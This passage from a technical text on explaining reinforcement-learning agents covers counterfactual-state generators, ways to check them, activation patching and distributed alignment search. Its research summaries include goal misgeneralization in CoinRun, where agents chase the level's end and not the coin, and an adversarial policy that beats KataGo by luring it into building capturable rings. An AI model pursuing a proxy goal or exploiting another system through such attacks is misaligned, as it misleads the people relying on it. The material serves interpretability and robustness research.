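The same division applies to agents. A claim about what the agent will do in use should rest on states that are reasonably well represented in data from that use, including its likely faults. Testing which input the policy responds to may need unreachable states, but they should be well formed and ideally no stranger than the question requires. For example, a battery reading of 130% is unnecessary when (15, off) is enough.

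Whether a state can happen is also a separate question from whether the agent trained on it. A technician can produce (15, off) by unscrewing the bulb, but the network still hasn't trained on it, so its response may be an artifact. Conversely, a robot trained in a simulator with faulty lamps has trained on (15, off) even if its real lamp never fails. Tests that separate structure from artifact address the concern about missing training, while showing that the state can occur in the warehouse does not.

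The explainer should tell the user which kind of state the explanation uses and which data was used to judge whether that state is realistic, because users may not notice a weak explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident.

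## Producing a counterfactual state and checking it

Once the explainer has decided how realistic the counterfactual state must be, she can retrieve one from recordings of the agent, generate one with a neural network, or make one in a simulator. All three methods can return a state that looks like a good explanation but isn't, so she also has to check the result.

### Three sources of states

A retrieved state is one that really occurred. The explainer searches the recordings for states in which the agent took the contrast action and picks the one most like the actual state. But there may be no close match. In the warehouse logs, the most similar record of the robot working may show it in a different aisle with a different load, so the user can't tell which difference mattered.

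A generator avoids this by making a new state that keeps most of the original. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that produce counterfactual states for agents. Three of them use *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

With a simulator, the explainer can edit a variable or search for a state by trying out actions. Editing gives the most control, since she can switch off the lamp without changing anything else. Searching guarantees that the state is reachable, but other variables also change while the agent acts. In the bicycle study by Gajcin and colleagues, two of the three search methods changed 57% and 59% of the state's features, not far below the generator's 69%.

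### The first generator for game images

An early paper by Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, explains why games needed a new method. Existing methods for photographs swapped or filled in regions of the image, which easily produces a picture that breaks the rules of the game. The full version, which Olson and colleagues published in 2021, works in five steps:

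1. Split the trained agent's network in two. The first part, *A*, turns the last four frames of the game into a list of 256 numbers, and the second part, π, turns those numbers into a probability for each action.
2. Train an *encoder* to compress the current frame into 16 numbers, and a *generator* to redraw the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
3. Train a *discriminator* to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, and train the encoder to make this impossible. Without this step, the generator could redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and make no use of the action probabilities.
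4. Train another pair of networks, *E*_w and *D*_w, to translate the agent's 256 numbers into a second, better-behaved space of 128 numbers and back. Many points in an ordinary network's internal space correspond to no sensible image, and the second space is meant to have fewer such holes.
5. Search the second space for a nearby point at which the agent's network favours the contrast action, and give the generator the action probabilities at that point, together with the 16 numbers from the original frame.

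The search in the last step looks for the point *z* that

minimises ‖*z* − *E*_w(*A*(*s*))‖² + log(1 − π(*D*_w(*z*), *a′*))

The first term penalises distance from the actual state, and the second falls as the contrast action *a′* becomes more probable. The formula resembles Wachter and colleagues' but measures distance in a representation derived from the agent's network instead of in the image.

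The generator receives only the new action probabilities, not the point itself, so the finished image is a prediction of what a similar scene would look like if the agent had those probabilities. The procedure does not ensure that the agent would take the contrast action if it received that image.

Some images also contained visible mistakes. One from the game Seaquest had two submarines, although the training data never showed more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished, which would be a serious problem in a game like Pong, where the ball is tiny.

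### What people learned from the images

Olson and colleagues tested their method on Space Invaders in two user studies. In the first, 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated how real 30 images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Images from the game averaged 4.97, and the method's counterfactual states averaged 4.00. Those from a simplified generator without the encoder, the discriminator and the second space averaged 1.93. The difference between the game images and the full method's images was not statistically significant, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the two looked equally real.

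In the second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal agent from a flawed one. The researchers trained the flawed agent with the part of the screen that contains its own ship masked, and it scored about as well as the normal agent. Participants watched each agent play a game and then studied ten counterfactual states for each. Half the participants saw generated states, and the other half saw nearest neighbours retrieved from 25 million recorded steps by comparing the agent's internal numbers.

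| | Generated states | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the exact flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody had named the exact flaw from the videos alone, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but participants often said the retrieved frames confused them.

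Olson and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off. Retrieved frames are always faithful to the game but often differ greatly from the original frame. Even with 25 million steps to choose from, some showed a game that had just restarted or one with many more or fewer enemies. Generated frames stay close to the original but are not always faithful to the game.

The study varied more than the source of the states. For generated states, the researchers chose the contrast action that required the largest change, while for retrieved states they chose the one with the nearest match. They also adjusted the generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see. The task suited the method because the flawed agent's ship did not move in any of the generated states. A participant could find the flaw by noticing which object did not move, without learning how the other objects affected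 the agent's choice.

### Translating between groups of states

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, use the contrast action more directly. They record an agent's games and sort the frames into groups by the action the agent chose. A network then learns to translate a frame from one group into another, much as image-editing networks turn horses into zebras. Its training has three aims:

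- The translated frame should look like a real one.
- A second network, which has learned to predict the agent's action from recorded frames, should assign the translated frame to the intended group.
- Translating the frame back should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The researchers also removed duplicate frames, dropped frames in which the recorded action was random, and balanced the group sizes. For one agent, skipping this preparation reduced the method's success rate from 59% to 45%.

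They counted a generated frame as a success when the real agent, given that frame, took the contrast action. Their method succeeded 46% to 70% of the time for three Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. The Space Invaders agents were the normal and flawed agents from the earlier user study. For them, the older method succeeded 18% and 17% of the time, about as often as picking one of the game's six actions at random. So images can help people spot a flaw even if the agent wouldn't take the contrast action in most of them.

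Huber and colleagues then asked 81 people to name the object that mattered most to each of the three Pac-Man agents, which had learned from different rewards. People who saw no counterfactual states scored an average of 0.80 out of 3, those who saw the older method's states scored 1.18, and those who saw the new method's scored 1.65. But seeing the states did not make people better at choosing which agent to use for a high score or for a long game. It also did not make them more satisfied, and some participants complained about artifacts in the images.

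### Features that merely accompany an action

This method uses the real policy only to sort the recorded frames into groups. During training, the second network replaces the policy and learns whatever distinguishes the groups, whether or not the policy uses it.

For the warehouse robot, the "dock" group contains the states from (0, on) to (19, on), and the "keep working" group contains those from (20, off) to (100, off). A generator that translates (15, on) into the "keep working" group might produce (20, off). It has to change both variables, because every recorded state in that group has the lamp off and a battery level of at least 20. The lamp, battery, either and double-check policies all produce the same recordings, so the generator learns from the same data whichever of them the robot has. If the robot has the battery policy, the generator changes the lamp even though it plays no part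 in the choice, and the user may well think that the lamp mattered.

Both research teams added random actions to the recordings. This gives the generator more variety, but it doesn't help here because nothing the robot does can separate the lamp from the battery.

The flawed Space Invaders agent did not have this problem, presumably because its ship's position revealed little about its next action. Other features are harder to judge. Olson and colleagues show a pair of images from the game Crazy Climber in which the climber's legs are positioned to move sideways in the original state and to climb in the counterfactual state. We can't tell from these images whether the agent chooses its move by the position of the legs or the legs simply show the effect of its previous moves.

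### Checking a single state

The first and easiest check is to give the state to the real policy and see whether it takes the contrast action. The input should have the same form as in ordinary operation, which can be difficult. The Atari agents receive four successive frames, but the generators produce only one, so Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it. Such an input shows no motion, which may explain some of the failures they recorded. A second useful check is to have the generator redraw the original frame without aiming for a different action. If the agent then acts differently, the redrawing itself affects its choice.

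Passing this check is not enough. Olson and colleagues point out that an agent may give the contrast action a high probability for an image that is obviously not from the game, or for one with changes too small to see.

The next step is to restore each changed feature by itself and rerun the policy each time. Suppose the generator returned (20, off) for the robot.

| Policy | Lamp restored: (20, on) | Battery restored: (15, off) | Changes needed |
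|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | docks | keeps working | lamp |
| Battery | keeps working | docks | battery |
| Either | docks | docks | both |
| Double-check | keeps working | keeps working | one of the two, no matter which |

Variables can matter even when restoring each one alone doesn't make the robot dock, as in the last row. The explainer should therefore also restore features cumulatively until the original action returns. She can't try every combination when there are many features. The bicycle generator changed about 26 of 38 features, so restoring them one at a time takes about 26 runs, while trying every combination would take about 67 million. In a game, she should restore whole objects through the simulator, not patches of pixels. If the restored state is unreachable, like (15, off), the agent's response may be an artifact.

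The third check is whether the simulator can get from the actual state to the counterfactual one. A simulator may load states that its own rules would never produce, so the explainer has to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the state. If chance affects the outcome, the explainer should run the sequence repeatedly. Gajcin and Dusparic ran each sequence ten times to estimate roughly how often the agent would take the contrast action at the end. If a limited search finds no route, one may still exist, but the explainer should not present the state as reachable.

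Finally, she should compare several counterfactual states. Ten images could show that the flawed agent's ship never moved, which a single image could not have done. But several states from one generator may share a fault, so states from another source are a better test. For the robot, one generator might return (20, off), (45, off) and (80, off), all of which change both variables.

*STACHE* provides such a comparison for agents whose states have a modest number of named variables. Starting from the actual state, it changes one variable by one step at a time and runs the real policy on each result. It returns all the nearest states in which the action changes, and also the connected region around the actual state in which the action stays the same. If one step means one battery point or one switch of the lamp, the results for the robot at (15, on) are:

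| Policy | Nearest state with another action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | (15, off) | 101 |
| Battery | (20, on) | 40 |
| Either | (20, off) | 121 |
| Double-check | (15, off) | 20 |

The nearest state is the same for the lamp and double-check policies, but the regions differ.

The region also helps show whether a choice is part of a pattern. *STACHE* examined a simulated taxi at different stages of training. In one state, the fully trained agent drove south towards its passenger, and it did the same throughout a region of 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north, away from the passenger, and changing any variable by a single step changed its action. We would learn little about how that agent generally chooses from a nearest counterfactual state.

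### Continuous actions and larger systems

These methods work best for agents with a few distinct actions. An insulin pump can vary its dose by any amount, so almost any change of state might alter the action slightly. The explainer then has to define the contrast as a range, such as a dose at least 50% larger. A similar problem arises even with the bicycle agent, which chooses two stations and moves up to ten bicycles between them. Gajcin and colleagues accepted any different action as the contrast, so a state in which the agent moved nine bicycles instead of ten would count.

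Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, change the actions instead of the state. Given a recorded sequence of actions *a*ᵢ, they look for a similar sequence *a′*ᵢ that would have earned more reward. The distance between the two is

*D* = Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *a′*ᵢ| / (|*a*ᵢ| + *δ*)

where the small number *δ* prevents division by zero. They train a second policy to maximise the expected total reward minus a multiple of this distance. In one simulated hour of a diabetes patient's treatment, the original insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8, and a sequence at distance 1.13 earned 13.7.

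They also tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing. The method found a better sequence of actions for 81% of the test cases, but running the original policy again found one for 61%. A better outcome on a second run is therefore weak evidence that the original actions were mistaken. The new runs also draw new chance events, whereas Pearl's method would infer the ones that actually occurred and keep them. Since the better actions come from a different policy, they show what the agent could have done but not why it acted as it did.

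*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain control systems, similarly compares the future states and rewards that would follow from different behaviour. A user can ask about another action at a given moment, or about replacing the whole policy with a simple on-off controller.

The bicycle study is the most detailed test of counterfactual states for self-adaptive systems, which adjust their own operation as conditions change. Gajcin and colleagues selected 100 of the 306 states the agent had met, choosing those where its best and worst actions differed greatly. All four methods found a counterfactual state for 99% of them, but only one for each. The researchers called a state plausible if it obeyed three rules about the stations' capacity, so the generator's plausibility score of 82% may be too high. They also measured speed, similarity and diversity, but none of their measures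 shows which of the changed features affected the agent's choice.

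## Telling policy structure from artifact in off-distribution states

Finding out which changed feature affected an agent's choice often requires a state that was absent from training, such as (15, off). The agent's response may reveal a dependence that also operates in ordinary states, or it may be an artifact. Researchers have studied this problem in game-playing networks by changing the game, or the network's internal record of it, in ways that went beyond the training data. Much of this work predates 2025 and concerns small networks, but it includes some of the clearest tests available.

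### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that runs right in these levels could be heading for the coin, heading for the wall or just running right. As with the robot's lamp and battery, we can't tell which from its ordinary behaviour.

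When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles competently, unlike the Amidar agents that stood still on altered boards, so the unfamiliar picture probably did not disrupt them. The researchers also tried levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, so it was not heading for the wall either.

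The number of coins collected would have been misleading. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, and the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from several random seeds, and Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). More varied training largely prevented it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. So such networks can learn to look for coins, but they didn't need to in the original levels.

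Suppose a user asks why the original agent jumped over a pit in an ordinary level. "To get the coin" is a poor answer, because the agent would probably have jumped even if the coin had been behind it.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers can also leave the game unchanged and alter what a network has recorded about it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello, a board game in which players change the colour of their opponent's discs by trapping rows of them. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, never the rules or the board, and learned to predict legal next moves rather than good ones. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

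To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal values. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for a probe of an untrained network. But a probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers adjusted the internal values until the probe predicted a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the edited board.

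This test used 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it can't. Each legal move missing from the network's top predictions counted as an error, as did each illegal move among them.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network can't have memorised moves for the unreachable boards, because no game can produce them. An arbitrary disturbance might have changed its predictions, but would be very unlikely to make them fit the rules on those boards. So the result is good evidence that the network had learned something general about how discs determine legal moves.

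However, the edited network was not operating quite normally. In one example, the researchers changed a disc in one layer and the next layer changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit in every later layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got the same result from the same network with a simpler edit. They found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, not as black or white. They could therefore change a disc's colour by adding a fixed vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

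Later studies of other networks gave mixed results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models learned the layout of the Othello board with up to 99% accuracy, and that their board features were very similar. But Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models for *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* and concluded that in most of them, the board found by a probe had no causal role in predicting moves. Balogh and Jelasity played legal moves designed to make the probe's board wrong. When models trained on 16 million human games then predicted an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 2% to 19% of the time, depending on the training method. A mistaken board therefore can't explain most of these errors. However, the probes used only the last layer, so the models might still have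 used a board recorded in earlier layers.

### Rare positions in Go

States that are rare in training can still matter if another player can bring them about. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was searching enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

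The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues contrast their method with another group's attack, which added two moves to a game. This made KataGo's input unrealistic, because the move history implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. In the ring attack, KataGo chooses all its own moves, so the resulting positions are on-policy for KataGo against this opponent, even though they are rare in self-play.

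Other networks share the weakness, and a human can exploit it too. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

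KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attack was under way. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but its win rate recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more extensive repairs. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded against each repair after the attacker had trained further.

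| Repair | Attacker's wins | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training that included ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new network with a different architecture | 78% | 65,536 |

The new network was a vision transformer trained only on its own games, and it processes the board differently from KataGo's network. It had the same weakness, so KataGo's architecture can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, though they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. People still report the weakness. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that one can beat the strongest programs by pretending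 to be hopeless at the game.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted this much better from the agent's internal values than from the board alone, and their predictions together looked like a plan.

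To test whether the agent acts on this plan, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added values to its network that the probes associate with never using the squares on the short route and with setting off along the long one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

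| Route edited | Success with the probes' values | Success with random values |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random values were of similar size, so they show what merely disturbing the network can do. They often sent the agent the long way round, and their success varied widely between sets. Without this comparison, a few successful edits would have been weak evidence that the agent was following a plan.

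Other results support the planning explanation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes predicted what it did later more accurately, as if it were using the time to improve its plan. During training, the probes became accurate around when the agent began to solve more levels if given this extra time.

### The case for artifacts

An agent's responses to off-distribution states can also be repeatable and still make poor explanations. The best-known cases are *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Searching for them is almost the same task as searching for the nearest counterfactual state, since both look for a small change that alters the output. One difference, according to Freiesleben, is that the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but can be right about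 the input in a counterfactual explanation. This criterion is hard to apply to agents because several actions may be acceptable in the same state.

Suppose an agent moves right in a game but would have moved left if faint noise had been added to the image. That counterfactual is true, but a user learns nothing from it about how the agent responds to enemies or walls.

A network's response to an adversarial change is not always an artifact, because it may reveal a pattern the network uses all the time. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images imperceptibly so that a classifier put them in the wrong classes, then labelled the images with those classes. A new classifier trained only on these images still did well on ordinary images with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't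 see but that help to predict the class of ordinary images. A response to such a pattern is not an artifact, but it is still a poor explanation for someone who can't recognise the pattern.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks in the same way except for the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on unusual data, such as images with altered contrast. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary data but behave differently elsewhere. If the warehouse robot's training was underspecified, the seed alone could determine what the robot does at (15, off).

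Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun as underspecified too, because the training levels don't determine whether the coin or the end of the level is the goal. Yet their agents ran right whichever seed they started from, so the network and training method apparently favoured one of the solutions the data allowed. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape.

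### Testing a response

These experiments suggest four tests of whether a response reveals the structure of the policy.

| Test | If the response passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same change by different routes. | It depends on something the routes have in common. | It depends on how someone made the state. |
| Increase the change in steps. | It varies with the feature in an orderly way. | It may hold only near one unusual state. |
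| Retrain the agent with new random seeds. | The training tends to produce it. | It is peculiar to some of the networks. |
| Look for its effects in ordinary or reachable states. | It helps to predict what the agent does in use. | There is no evidence yet that it matters in use. |

The test of different routes is only as good as the independence of the routes. If the robot sees its lamp through a camera, an engineer could unscrew the bulb, cover the lamp or edit the camera image. A robot that docks only when she edits the image is probably responding to the editing. Othello-GPT passed a version of this test, but both teams of researchers used probes to design their edits, so the routes shared some assumptions. Reachable boards allow a more independent comparison. The unedited network almost always predicts legal moves after a real game, so the edited network's legal predictions match what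 the unedited network would do if a game had led to that board.

For the second test, the explainer should vary the feature she is asking about, not just make the state more unusual. With the lamp off, she could lower the battery from 30 to 0 one point at a time. If the robot docks at 15, keeps working at 14 and docks again at 13, "the battery was low" is a poor description of what the robot responds to.

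Chess experiments show why a state's general strangeness is a poor way to tell policy structure from artifact. Balogh and Jelasity began games with random legal moves, then had an opponent try to make a model trained on human games predict an illegal move. The strongest attack succeeded less than 40% of the time after a familiar opening, 67% after ten random moves by each player, and 86% after thirty. The trend shows that the model had not learned the rules in a general form, but it doesn't identify a feature that the model relies on. A steady rise also doesn't rule out an adversarial pattern, because strengthening such a pattern can increase its effect too.

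A response can fail the third test without being an artifact. If one seed produces a robot that follows its lamp and another produces one that follows its battery, the two robots dock for different reasons and need different explanations. The failure rules out only the broader claim that robots with this training follow their lamps. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a sensible policy, as the vision transformer's weakness in Go shows.

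The fourth test is the most informative about behaviour in use. KataGo's weakness passed this test when people exploited it in ordinary games on a public server. The Sokoban probes also passed, because their readings predicted the agent's later moves in 1,000 unedited episodes. For the warehouse robot, an engineer could search the logs for days when the bulb had failed and use her result at (15, off) to predict what the robot did on those days.

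### A fact about the network or a reason for the action

A response can be a real and lasting feature of a network without being the reason for a particular action. KataGo's weakness with rings was present in every game it played. That weakness helps explain why KataGo failed to save a ring that a weak human player would have saved, but it doesn't explain an opening move on an almost empty board.

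Different parts of one network can also depend on different features. The CoinRun agent's network has a part that chooses actions and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was highest beside the end wall, and that it did not differ significantly when a coin was in view. When the agent could pass through the wall, it kept going even though the critic's estimate fell, so someone who examined only the critic might wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

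A network may also have more than one way of reaching the same answer. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as the rules require, with an average of 0.11 errors. So the network could use the board in these positions, but this doesn't show that it needed the whole board to predict a particular move.

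The same problem can arise with the warehouse robot. Suppose its policy is a neural network and the robot keeps working at (15, off). The robot may dock because the lamp is lit, or it may dock because of the battery level and fail to do so when the network receives an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Either way, it would have kept working if the lamp had been off. In the second case, however, the lit lamp is like the current in the robot's motors, which the robot needed in order to dock but which nobody would call the reason it docked.

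An engineer can test this with a different change that is equally unfamiliar to the network. She could keep the battery at 15 and the lamp on, but give the network a load reading that never occurred in training. If the robot again keeps working, unfamiliar inputs may be disrupting its usual response. She could also set the battery to 60 with the lamp on, where a robot that follows its lamp would dock. If the robot docks there and still docks with the unfamiliar load reading, she has good evidence that the lamp made it dock. If the results are inconclusive, she can still warn the warehouse that the robot keeps working when its battery is low and its lamp is off, without giving the lamp as the reason for yesterday's trip.

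## Changing the agent's internal activations instead of its input

An unfamiliar input can disrupt a network in several places at once, which makes the response hard to interpret. The engineer can instead give the robot an ordinary input and change some of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between the input and the action. For example, she could leave the battery at 15 and the lamp on, and alter only the network's internal record of the lamp.

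Another reason to intervene inside the network is that changing an input can show that it matters, but not which steps of the computation carry its influence. Intervening is also useful because some things that explain an action are not inputs. For example, the Sokoban agent's plan existed only in its activations, so researchers had to edit it there. But editing activations also puts the network in a counterfactual state, which may never arise in ordinary operation.

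### Copying part of one run into another

Most experiments of this kind use *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations during one run with their values from another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as a layer.
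2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Look at the answer. If it is "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling the location.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying all of one layer's activations from another run has exactly the same effect as changing the input, provided that each layer reads only the one before it. To learn more than an input change would reveal, one has to copy only part of a layer, which mixes activations from two runs in a combination that may never have occurred.

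The part need not be a set of neurons. Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Let **h** be the activations in the run to be changed, **h**ₛ those in the run that supplies the new value, and **d** a direction of length 1. Patching along **d** gives

**ĥ** = **h** + ((**h**ₛ − **h**) · **d**) **d**

The result has the second run's value along **d** and keeps the first run's values in all directions at right angles to it.

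### Learning which direction to copy

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds such directions by training. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it in 2023. To look for the robot's record of its lamp, an engineer would take these steps:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the behaviour, such as "the robot docks if and only if it registers a lit lamp".
2. Take pairs of inputs. For each pair, use the causal model to work out what the robot would do with the first input if it registered the lamp as it is in the second.
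3. Patch along a trial direction from the second run into the first.
4. Adjust the direction, but not the network's weights, so that the patched network becomes more likely to give the predicted action.
5. Test the finished direction on new pairs. The share of pairs for which the patched network gives the predicted action is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Step 4 minimises

−(1/*N*) Σₖ log *p*(*c*ₖ | *x*ₖ, **ĥ**ₖ)

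where *c*ₖ is the predicted action for pair *k*, *x*ₖ is the first input and **ĥ**ₖ the patched activations.

DAS still requires the engineer to use unusual inputs. In the robot's ordinary states, any two inputs that differ in the lamp also have battery levels on opposite sides of 20, so a direction that carries the battery level could be mistaken for one that carries the lamp. To tell them apart, she needs pairs such as (15, on) and (15, off).

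### Why patching leaves the ordinary range

Patching shows how a network ordinarily operates only if the network could be in the altered state. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a fundamental assumption of the method, observe that researchers often don't test it, and prove that it can fail even in a very simple case.

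Suppose that a network has two neurons and that its ordinary activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on the edge of the circle. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 ≈ 1.41*r*

So the patched point lies well outside the circle, although both of its coordinates came from ordinary runs.

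Almost any other shape has the same problem. Swapping coordinates is safe only if the ordinary region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A region without dents or holes meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The robot's ordinary states don't meet it either. Swapping the lamps between (15, on) and (60, off) gives (15, off) and (60, on), the two problem states described earlier.

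Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two groups of activations.
- *Sparse autoencoders* re-express activations as combinations of a few features, and the experimenter puts the reconstruction back into the network.
- The third method was a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to copy.

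Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from ordinary ones than sets of ordinary activations were from each other. They add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether such a divergence matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Let ψ be the function that the later layers compute and *X* a set of activations. Grant and colleagues define the *behavioural null-space* as the set of all changes **v** for which

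ψ(**x** + **v**) = ψ(**x**) for every **x** in *X*

They regard this kind of divergence as *harmless* for most claims about what ψ computes, because it doesn't affect the output. It could still mislead someone studying the individual steps within ψ.

Divergence can be *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs but affects the output after the edit. In one example, a small network answers "A" if any of its three neurons is active. Ordinary inputs of class A activate the first or second neuron, and the two ordinary inputs of class B activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to the class-B inputs changes both answers to "A". But for one of them, the only active neuron is the third, which no ordinary input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both edits as successes.

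An edit to an agent's activations can also seem to do nothing in one context and change the output in another. The agent might act normally in one aisle and strangely in the next. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in several and reporting any divergence outside the null-space.

They stress that a hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network ordinarily uses a certain direction to choose its action, but not necessarily the claim that someone could control the action by changing that direction.

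To keep edits closer to ordinary activations, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each edit, one finds ordinary runs in which the variables already have the values that the edit should produce, and averages their activations to get a target **h**_CL. The penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, is

½‖**ĥ** − **h**_CL‖² − ½ cos(**ĥ**, **h**_CL)

where the second term rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an accuracy above 99%. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that were absent from their training. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a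 smaller distance doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and they offer no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues had already described how DAS could find a hidden pathway by combining two directions, neither of which would work alone. A *disconnected* direction differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction could affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along a mixture of the two uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the dormant one.

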